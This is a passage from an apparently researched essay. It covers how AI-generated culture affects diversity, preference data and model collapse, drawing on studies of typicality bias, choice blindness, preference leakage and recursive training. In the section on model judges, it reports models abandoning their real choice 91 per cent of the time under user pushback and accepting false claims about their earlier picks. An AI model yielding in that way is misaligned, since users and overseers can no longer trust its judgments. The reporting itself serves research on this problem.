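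Players can adopt new moves and still become more alike. After AlphaGo, professionals widely took up an early corner invasion that teachers had long discouraged. The move added variety to Go when only a few players tried it, but once most professionals played it, their openings could become more alike, even though all of them differed from the openings of 2015. A study comparing new works with old ones could therefore find a rise in novelty in the same years that a study comparing new works with each other finds a decline in diversity.

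Go also has a clear test of quality that music and fiction lack. Sceptical players will accept a strange move if it wins games, and a program can discover such moves by playing millions of games against itself. Zhong and colleagues expect AI to help most in fields like Go, where the goal is fixed, and see more risk from heavy use in fields where people must also find new goals.

Image generators can still supply new combinations. Han and colleagues mention hundreds of designs for an avocado-shaped chair, which a designer can look through in a few minutes. For an odd design to become a lasting style, someone has to pick it and other people have to copy it. If most people pick the chair that looks most familiar, hundreds of new designs may add little variety to what gets made.

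## How reliable is preference data collected in a flooded culture?

When people pick the avocado chair that looks most familiar, their choices can also become preference data that trains the next image generator to make more chairs like it. Preference data comes from four main sources, and a flood of AI-generated works could distort each of them.

| Source | Example | What a flood could change |
|---|---|---|
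| Paid comparisons | Experts rank four songs made from one prompt | Raters grow used to AI style, and more pairs are nearly tied |
| User ratings | A Suno user prefers one of two versions | People mark a work down because they suspect AI made it |
| Plays and shares | Listeners replay a song | Bots, playlists and recommendation rules drive the counts |
| Model judges | An automatic score selects the best songs | The judge scores works by related models |

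The last column is mostly inference. Researchers have found several biases in comparisons and model judges, but they haven't measured how those biases change as AI-generated works become more common.

### When plays count as votes

Plays are cheap to collect but weak evidence of liking. Deezer's recommendation rules probably lower the counts for AI-generated songs, while bots raise them.

Suppose 70 of 100 listeners replay a folk song and the other 30 replay a ballad. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, which converts win rates into rewards, the folk song's reward is higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85. A fraudster's bots then play the ballad 170 times, so 85 per cent of its 200 plays are fake, the highest share of fake plays Deezer reported for AI-generated tracks. A company that treats every play as a vote would give the ballad a lead of ln(200/70), or 1.05. A generator trained on those rewards would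 make more ballads, although most human listeners preferred the folk song.

It isn't clear how many companies train generators on play counts. A company that gets its data from a streaming service could leave out the plays the service has identified as fake, but a company that copies public counts could not. Fraudsters have less reason to fake a choice between two versions of a song, because that choice earns no royalties.

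### Why raters favour typical work

Honest human raters can also push a model towards a narrow range of outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this mode collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to favour familiar, predictable text over equally good unusual text. They model the reward that raters' judgments imply for an output *y* as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

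plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so makes no difference. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the output's true quality, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the base model, the model as it stands after pretraining, gives to it. The base model has learned from a vast amount of text, so this probability is a rough measure of how typical an output is. If α is positive, typical outputs get a bonus.

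Preference training then looks for output probabilities π that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one output to another no longer helps, which means that $r(y) - \beta \log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ is the same for every output. Solving for π gives

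$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Inserting the biased reward turns the bonus into an extra power of the base probability:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several outputs are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ matters. Suppose a base model ends a story with a reunion 50 per cent of the time, a death 30 per cent and a joke 20 per cent, and all three endings are equally good. If α equals β, γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which become about 66, 24 and 11 per cent when divided by their sum. If β is only a quarter of α, γ is 5 and the model ends with a reunion 92 per cent of the time. Raters who only slightly favour typical endings can therefore produce a model that rarely writes any other kind.

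To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

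The bias may be smaller than these figures suggest. When two answers are equally correct, the more probable one may also be clearer or better organised, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't biased. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found it hard to separate predictability from quality in stories. When they made a small model write less predictably, some of its stories stopped making sense. In one, a character asks how a river can be missing from a map that shows it. The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six pairs.

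The estimates also can't go directly into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole output. Their data are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular amount of sharpening.

Supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, also narrows a model's output. In one test, Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model write poems, and scored their diversity by how much the poems' embeddings differed. The base model scored 45.4 per cent, which fell to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after preference training. About 70 per cent of the loss therefore occurred before preference training began.

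Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that larger base models wrote more varied stories, but among the versions that companies had trained to follow instructions, larger models mostly wrote less varied ones. In the researchers' own fine-tuning experiments, training on more examples reduced diversity further. They argue that the examples cover a narrower range than the web does, and that larger models learn that range more exactly.

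### Asking for a range of answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no retraining. The user asks for five stories, each with its probability, instead of one. A model that has collapsed onto its most typical story still has a most typical set of stories, which is more varied. The user can also ask only for stories with a probability below, say, 10 per cent.

This technique, called verbalized sampling, made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those produced by asking for one at a time. In the poem test, the preference-trained model kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 24 per cent with ordinary requests. Ordinary requests for stories that began "Without a goodbye" produced three in which a woman called Elara vanishes. Verbalized sampling produced stories featuring an email from a departing friend, the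 death of the last star and a DJ who collapses during a dance.

People also noticed the difference. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list, while for poems and stories the stated probabilities mattered more. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried a reduced version, asking a small model for a single story that it would write less than 10 per cent of the time. That story was less predictable than an ordinary one in only 11 of 29 pairs. This is a weaker test than trying the full method, and Zhang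 and colleagues had found that larger models benefit more.

Verbalized sampling also leaves the preference data as it was, so an ordinary request still produces the typical story.

### If AI style becomes the familiar style

If AI-generated works became what raters know best, typicality bias could lead them to favour AI style. They would then choose smooth ballads in comparisons because those sounded normal, and generators trained on those comparisons would produce more such ballads. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues measured a preference for text to which base models assign high probability, but did not test whether exposure to AI-generated text changes what people prefer.

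There are reasons to doubt that exposure to AI style makes people like it more. Smith found that seeing AI-generated landscapes three times hardly changed how much people liked them, and podcasters dropped "delve" around the time it became known as a ChatGPT word. If AI style comes to seem low-quality, raters may penalise it. Ordinary listeners still hear very little AI-generated music. Paid raters may be more affected, since many of them spend hours comparing AI outputs.

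If raters' idea of normal did shift, hiring more of them would not correct the error. Suppose 10,000 raters make independent errors of about one point each. Their average will be off by only about 0.01 points. But if they all overvalue smooth singing by 0.2 points, the average will be off by 0.2 however many raters there are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about stress rather than familiarity. Stress could change what raters reward if many of them work under the same conditions. They propose a way to look for such shifts but haven't measured any.

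A test would need a fixed set of story pairs that experts consider equally good, with one story in each pair closer to AI style. Researchers could measure that closeness with two base models, one trained only on text from before 2022 and the other on recent text. If the recent model assigns a story a much higher probability than the older model does, the story is typical of the AI era in particular. The researchers would then randomly assign some raters to read AI-generated fiction for several months and others to read older fiction, and have both groups judge the pairs before and after. If the first group's preferences shifted towards the AI-era stories, that would support the inference. Repeating the test with new raters every year would show whether the wider public's taste was also shifting, though not why.

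### Choices that people don't remember making

Raters may not hold their preferences firmly in the first place. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted a psychology experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched what they chose. Fifty people read pairs of chatbot answers, picked the better one in each pair and explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. People failed to notice 91 per cent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

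Many people then justified the answer they had rejected. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment shows that a written justification is poor evidence that a rater had a considered preference. It doesn't show that 91 per cent of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after people had clicked, and a company would normally have stored the original click. People also couldn't see both answers when they wrote their explanations, so some may have forgotten which one they had preferred. Some explanations still matched the original choice, even though the person hadn't reported a swap. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, which is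 a better sign that preferences were weak.

Wu then tested how much wrong labels harm reward models by randomly swapping some labels before training. The earlier ballad beats a folk song 73 per cent of the time because its reward is 1 higher. If 10 per cent of the labels are swapped, the ballad's recorded win rate falls to 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or 68 per cent, and the reward difference shrinks to about 0.77. The ballad still wins more often, so checking only which song wins would not reveal the error.

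Wu's results followed this pattern. Swapping 10 per cent of labels lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but swapping about 16 per cent halved its average reward difference. In a larger model, swapping 33 per cent did the same. With half the labels swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of many answers was no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew.

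Labelling errors did the most harm when the two options had similar rewards. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest reward differences, the smaller reward model's ranking reversed on 40 per cent of pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Swapping the 30 per cent with the largest differences reversed only 23 per cent. If AI-generated music fills the market with songs of similar appeal, more comparisons will be close, and the same carelessness among raters could do more damage.

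### When models do the judging

A company can avoid tired or careless raters by having a language model compare the outputs. Wu also tested fifteen models as judges by telling them they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but some did so only because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 52 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. When a user pushed back, the median model among the thirteen with clean results abandoned its real choice 91 per cent of the time.

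An AI judge can also favour works by related models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of a small model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini's, then had GPT-4o and Gemini compare the two copies' answers. Each judge tended to favour the copy trained on that judge's answers.

The score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own copy exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that copy. If GPT-4o gives its own copy a win rate of 60 per cent and Gemini gives it 40 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, and GPT-4o's rate is 20 per cent above that average. The results below average the two judges' scores.

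| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Preference leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The effect doesn't appear between every pair of judges. It was close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It was larger for questions without a single right answer, such as writing tasks, than for mathematics. It also grew steadily as the judge's answers made up more of the training data, and there was no safe threshold.

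The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from a model trained on their own outputs, so telling them not to favour those answers is unlikely to work. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, this favouritism, known as preference leakage, fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent between the GPT and Gemini judges. In a separate test on answers that people had also judged, correcting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples more than halved its bias.

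These were chatbot answers rather than songs or novels, but if many novelists draft with the same chatbot, an AI judge related to that chatbot might favour their books over those written without it. Using judges from several unrelated companies would reduce that risk, unless they had all been trained on the same AI-generated text.

Post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining, may make a model write predictably. In September 2026, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether it also teaches the model to reward predictable writing. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through each stage of training. At every stage, the model wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

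Training made the models' stories more predictable. As measured by a base model from outside the family, surprise per token fell by 7 to 9 per cent in one family and 24 to 25 per cent in the other. Training hardly changed the models' taste as judges. When they were asked which of two stories was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten writing prompts, so a shift of about five points is still possible in the pairs that differed most.

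Training did make judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the stories appeared. They also stopped answering sensibly when asked which story was "more creative". Asked this, one trained judge chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87 per cent of the time, although it usually chose correctly when asked which was "better". A company that used such a judge to search for original writing might reward nonsense. Larger models may behave differently.

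### Elias, the lighthouse keeper

Models repeat some surprisingly specific details. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from different developers for 20,000 stories, with simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of the same eleven words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. Half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56 per cent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

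Human fiction doesn't explain this, since "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels and is also rare in web fiction. Hamilton and Mimno therefore searched the published training data of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data, 3,053 (just under 4 per cent) included one of the eleven words. The share was 3 per cent in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8 per cent in the preference data and 11 per cent in the data for a final stage of reinforcement learning.

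A small number of examples may therefore have had a very large influence. But Hamilton and Mimno matched words and did not retrain the model without those 3,053 stories, so they haven't shown that the stories caused the habit. In the preference data, they counted only the answers that raters or judges had accepted. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, the comparisons would not have trained the model to mention them more. The researchers suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice.

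Typicality bias alone doesn't explain the name "Elias" well either. Sharpening makes a base model's most probable outputs more frequent, and "Elias" was rare in the pretraining data. But it might still be a probable name in the kind of story a chatbot writes when given no other instructions.

Telling a model to avoid these names doesn't solve the problem. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) compared eight approaches in 44,782 stories by 20 models. When the most common names were banned, the models began to repeat new ones. Repetition fell by 89 per cent when a model wrote the story with blanks for the names and then proposed five sets of names with probabilities. Adding a counter that penalised names used in earlier stories brought the reduction to 95 per cent. The counter matters in a flood because users can't see that many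 other people have received the same name. It controls only names, so the stories could still share a plot.

### Kitsch, and models that were too varied

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* argues more broadly that current training almost necessarily produces kitsch. It uses the philosopher Tomas Kulka's definition, in which kitsch depicts something that reliably stirs common emotions, in a conventional form that anyone can recognise at once, and adds little to how people see the subject. According to the paper, learning to predict the next word favours common emotions and conventional phrasing, preference training favours whatever pleases many raters, and a model has nothing of its own to express because it has no artistic intention.

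The paper's reader study partly supports this. Readers who understood kitsch as writing that is easy to take in favoured GPT-4o's story in 80 per cent of ratings when they found it the kitschier of the two, and in 52 per cent when they didn't. Training a model on the preferences of readers like these would push it towards kitsch.

But the study didn't compare GPT-4o before and after preference training, so it can't show which stage of training was responsible. The way the researchers generated the stories may also have added sentiment. They first had GPT-4o reduce each human story to a one-line premise, and the published example, about a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", might lead a human writer to produce kitsch too.

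In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) argue that training need not make models too uniform. They measure the probability that two answers to the same prompt match, then divide the model's probability by that for people. In the earlier example, where three endings have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, two stories have the same ending with a probability of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. After sharpening to 66, 24 and 11 per cent, that probability rises to 0.50. The ratio is therefore 1.3, and a ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than its target.

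Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models were too uniform at first, with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, the typical ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 for every model on every survey. For computer programs, the researchers measured similarity instead of exact matches. Two of the four models started out more varied than human programmers and two started out less varied. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four closer to the human level.

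Fine-tuning on too few examples could make matters worse. The model that started closest to the human level on the surveys reached a ratio of 2.2 on one of them early in fine-tuning before recovering.

These results are evidence against the claim that narrowing is inevitable, but they don't show that preference training avoids it. Skobelev and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and they note that the narrowing caused by preference training can persist however much preference data a company collects. The results also cover survey answers and programs, not stories, and a model can match the variety of human work without matching its quality.

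Their findings fit with those of Springer and colleagues, who saw diversity fall as they added fine-tuning examples. In both cases the model's diversity moved towards that of its examples, which was high in the human surveys and low in the chatbot answers. Springer and colleagues prevented most of the loss by changing the training. During pretraining, their models learned to write a short plan of a text's topic and content before the text, and fine-tuning did not change how they chose the plan. For stories, this closed about 85 per cent of the diversity gap between their largest fine-tuned model and its base model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that change preference training with a similar aim, for example by keeping good but rare answers in the data or by rewarding novelty directly.

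All of these methods need a target. A company that wants its model's fiction to be as varied as human fiction has to decide which human fiction to measure. If it samples recent self-published novels, many of them will contain AI text.

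## Does training on AI-generated culture make models worse?

Companies that train models on recent novels, songs or web pages now train them partly on synthetic data, meaning data that other models produced, and often don't know which parts are synthetic. In experiments where each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the models get worse and rare kinds of work disappear from what they produce. Models that also keep training on older human work decline much less on average, although they can still lose rare styles.

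### How rare works disappear

Suppose one song in every thousand is a sea shanty, and a generator produces shanties at exactly that rate. It makes 1,000 songs, and its successor trains on those songs alone. Each song has a 0.999 chance of not being a shanty, so the chance that the collection contains none is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

In that case the successor has no shanties to learn from, and neither does any later generator. If some shanties do get through, they could still be missing from the next collection of 1,000 songs. After ten rounds, there is about an 84 per cent chance that shanties have died out. In the runs where they survive, they have usually become more common, averaging about six songs in a thousand. Similar arithmetic applies to neutral copying among people.

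A genre's survival depends on how many examples of it the catalogue contains, and its share of the catalogue matters only because it affects that number. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text. A genre with ten songs in a catalogue of a thousand has only about an 18 per cent chance of dying out within ten rounds. At the same share as before, shanties would have about 1,000 examples in a catalogue of a million songs and be safe for a long time. But a village style with a single recording in the larger catalogue would be as fragile as shanties were in the small one.

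Qualities that vary by degree, such as tempo, can narrow in a similar way. Suppose tempos follow a bell curve. In each round, a program draws 100 songs from the curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those 100 tempos most probable. The new curve is slightly too narrow on average, because the program measures the spread around the sample's own average, which always fits the sample a little better than the true average does. With 100 songs, the expected variance (the square of the standard deviation) shrinks by 1 per cent per round. After 100 rounds, the share that remains is on average

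$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\right)^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A few runs that keep much more variance pull this average up, and a typical run keeps only about 13 per cent of the original variance. The lost variance reappears as differences between runs, because each curve's centre drifts. One run may end with only fast songs and another with only slow ones. A standard correction removes the 1 per cent bias, but Suresh and colleagues show that the curve still narrows to almost nothing after about as many rounds as there are samples in each round. With a million songs per round, that would take about a million rounds.

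### A model trained on its own text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the idea that training on AI output makes models worse widely known. The researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

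The researchers scored the models by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. The first model scored 34, meaning its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Later generations trained without any of the original articles scored 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers mixed a random tenth of the original data into each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

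Given one prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about churches. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations lost variety and added mistakes at the same time. They produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also more text that the first model would almost never have produced.

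The shanty calculation includes only the error that comes from a limited sample. Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources of error: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. Their decision to generate text by searching for highly probable continuations, instead of drawing tokens at random, could also have contributed. The repetition was not the whole problem, though, because perplexity doubled when they penalised repeated phrases.

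### Keeping the old data

In Shumailov's harshest test, each new dataset replaced the previous one. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers keep the earlier datasets too. The team trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for young children. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the team trained a new model either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far.

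Error on the original kind of story rose from round to round with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Accumulation also provides more data. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers trained models on wholly synthetic datasets that grew just as fast. Those models still got worse, but more slowly than with replacement.

They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. Each round, the current model labels a new batch of examples, with some random noise. If the batch replaces the old data, every round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, the batch in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total, so its noise shifts the new model 1/*i* as far. The expected squared error grows by the square of that:

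$$E_n = E_1\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1$$

Errors in the table are multiples of the first model's error. The last row, included for comparison, assumes that every batch is as good as the original data.

| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 |
| Growing synthetic dataset, no original data | 2.9 | 5.2 |
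| Original data and every synthetic batch | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Equally large dataset, all human-made | about 0.1 | about 0.01 |

Gerstgrasser's findings are consistent with Shumailov's. Both teams saw models deteriorate when synthetic data replaced all the original data, and both saw much less damage when some original data remained. But Gerstgrasser's team emphasises average error, while Shumailov's emphasises the loss of rare material. Limiting average error doesn't guarantee that a model will retain rare forms such as shanties.

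### When more data stops helping

The last two rows of the table show why a limit on error is less reassuring than it sounds. A hundred times as much human data would cut the error to about a hundredth, but a hundred batches of mostly synthetic data leave it 63 per cent higher than at the start. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study this loss of progress. For linear regression on a mixture of human and synthetic examples, they find that

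$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *d* is the number of quantities the model has to learn, and σ² is the noise in the examples. The synthetic share is *p*, and *c*² measures the synthetic source's systematic error. More data shrinks σ²*d*/*n* but leaves *p*²*c*² unchanged, so the error cannot fall below *p*²*c*². Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and say that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can cause it.

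The floor can be very low, however, and it disappears if the synthetic source makes no systematic errors. With *d* at 100 and both σ² and *c*² at 1, a synthetic share of 10 per cent sets the floor at 0.01, which equals the sampling error from 10,000 examples. A share of 1 per cent sets it at 0.0001, and a company would need about a million examples to bring sampling error down to that level.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 language models on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text made the models improve more slowly as the training data grew. Based on their theory, the researchers expect the improvement eventually to stop or become very slow. In a test with synthetic text alone, larger models did better at first, but smaller ones overtook them once the training data exceeded about 30 billion tokens.

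### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether the same result shows that a model has collapsed. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any increase in error, an unlimited increase, and the loss of rare data. Shumailov's proof about bell curves shows how easily these definitions get mixed up. In that proof, the fitted curve narrows and also moves ever further from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows without limit because the curve's centre wanders, not because the curve narrows.

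Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error for models trained on the web, but they expect some rare data to disappear and can't say how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also worked on Gerstgrasser's study, so the two papers aren't independent evidence for optimism. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, are more alarmed and describe collapse as generally irreversible. That is true if models train only on model output, since a lost genre can't return by itself. But a company that still has recordings of shanties can add them back to the training data.

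### Which assumptions fit the web

Accumulation describes the web better than replacement does, because training a model doesn't remove existing data. The datasets for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens over three versions. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis (Ott, 2025), strengthens the theory by proving that a bell curve fitted to accumulating data almost certainly keeps some of its spread. However, companies usually train on a selection of the available data. In experiments where the selection stays the same size while the pool grows, error seems to level off, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it must.

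Gerstgrasser's calculation is also pessimistic in that it adds no new human work after the first round. People are still uploading new music, and some streaming services are removing AI-generated tracks, so a music catalogue may keep a larger human share than simple accumulation implies. But some of the proofs that error stays limited hold only if AI output grows by no more than a fixed amount each round, and uploads of AI-generated music have been growing faster than that.

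Another difference is that many models learn from one another. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies unplanned exchanges, in which a company collects web data that happens to include a competitor's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) works out which models in such a network collapse, meaning that their error is far higher than it would have been with the same amount of human data.

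Imagine four music generators that retrain every year on fresh data:

| Generator | Trains on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its own songs | Collapses |
| B | Human recordings and A's songs | Collapses |
| C | Human recordings | Stays accurate |
| D | C's songs | Stays accurate |

Generator D never receives a human recording, but it learns from a generator that does. Generator B has human recordings and still collapses, because A's growing errors enter its training every year. Under this theory, a company therefore needs to know where its synthetic data came from as well as how much of it there is. Wu and colleagues add that earlier theory suggests models can perform better but become more alike when every model learns from all the others. The separate loops in the bell-curve example drifted apart and so kept some variety between them, but models that all learn from each other could lose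 that variety too.

None of these theories fully describes how AI-generated songs reach a training set. People usually choose which outputs to publish, and that choice can change the outcome of retraining, as the next section explains.

### Synthetic data made on purpose

Companies also make synthetic training data deliberately. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes NVIDIA's software for producing it and cites work on rephrasing web pages, writing artificial textbooks and generating trillions of synthetic tokens. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing page, perhaps turning a rambling forum post into clear questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the result may contain fewer systematic errors (a smaller *c*² in Dohmatob's formula) than text a model writes from scratch. But rephrasing can remove dialect, slang and odd phrasing, which a model of culture might need to learn.

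Models can learn a lot from wholly synthetic text. Small models learned to write coherent, simple English from two collections of AI-generated stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the "original" data in Gerstgrasser's language experiments, and Mixtral wrote the original stories in Dohmatob's. These experiments therefore measure how models drift from an earlier model's stories, and are weaker evidence of what happens to the full variety of human writing.

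Careful selection can make synthetic data more useful than human data for some purposes. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write practice problems in mathematics, science and other subjects, and a stronger model checked the answers. One model, Qwen-3-4B, initially averaged 71.1 per cent on four tests. Training on ordinary self-written problems raised its average to 71.5 per cent, training on human-written problems to 71.9 per cent, and training on synthetic problems aimed at its weaknesses to 72.9 per cent.

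Some other methods of reducing collapse don't depend on checking for right answers, which songs don't have. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that a modified training objective reduced collapse in tests with Llama 3 and Gemma 3 without lowering overall performance. Those tests covered mathematics, logic and factual recall, so they don't show whether the method would preserve a literary style.

### Better averages, missing genres

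A model can improve on average while getting much worse at one genre. Suppose shanties are one song in a thousand, and a generator has the same average error on them as on other songs. If a new generator's error is 2 per cent lower on other songs but twice as high on shanties, its overall error is 0.999 × 0.98 + 0.001 × 2, or about 0.981 times the old one. The company would see a 1.9 per cent improvement and would need a separate test on shanties to find the problem.

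Rare genres can become rarer in a model's output even when AI-generated work is added to the human-made training data instead of replacing it. Suppose a company starts with a million human-made songs, including 1,000 shanties, and adds nine million AI-generated songs with no shanties. Shanties fall from one in a thousand songs to one in ten thousand, and a generator that reproduces those proportions will make them a tenth as often.

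A large sample also offers little protection if the generator overproduces common works. Many programs have a temperature setting, and lowering it makes probable outputs more frequent. Suppose a low setting squares the probabilities of shanties and of all other songs before the program chooses between them. Shanties then fall from one song in a thousand to about one in a million in a single round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose faster under replacement when they generated stories at a low temperature. Preference training can similarly narrow a model's output, so rare works may be scarce in synthetic data from the start.

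Gerstgrasser's image experiment is the most direct evidence of lost coverage. The researchers retrained a small image generator on photographs of celebrities' faces and kept all the old data. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. Average error also rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The researchers noticed the missing glasses by looking at samples and did not measure how often glasses appeared, so the experiment doesn't show how fast they disappeared.

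Luo and colleagues trained a text model, a version of Llama 3, on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems. It improved on some skills it already had, such as problems about money, and got worse at some that were already weak, such as algebra and scheduling. An average score can hide such losses, but a decline in algebra is only weak evidence of how a model would handle a dialect or a genre.

None of these experiments retrained a music generator or followed a dialect over several generations. Researchers could run the music experiment with a fixed collection of human recordings from several hundred genres, including some with fewer than 50 examples. After each round, they would measure the generator's error on each genre and count how often it produced that genre without being asked. They would also need to request the rare genres by name, because a generator that never produces a shanty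 unasked but makes a good one on request has a much smaller problem than one that can no longer make one.

### Filters and old archives

A company can try to remove AI-generated works before training through provenance filtering, which uses evidence of where a work came from, such as a label, a hidden watermark added by the generator, or a detector's result. Suppose half of 100,000 new recordings are AI-generated and a detector performs as well as Deezer says its own does. It would miss about 100 of the 50,000 AI-generated recordings and wrongly remove fewer than five human-made ones. The AI-generated share would fall from 50 to 0.2 per cent, and the error floor in Dohmatob's formula would fall by a factor of more than 60,000.

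New generators could make filtering much less effective. If the detector missed a tenth of the AI-generated recordings, the missed ones would make up 9 per cent of what remained. Mixed authorship also makes text harder to filter than recordings. Ott describes an approach in which developers give suspected AI text less weight instead of deleting it.

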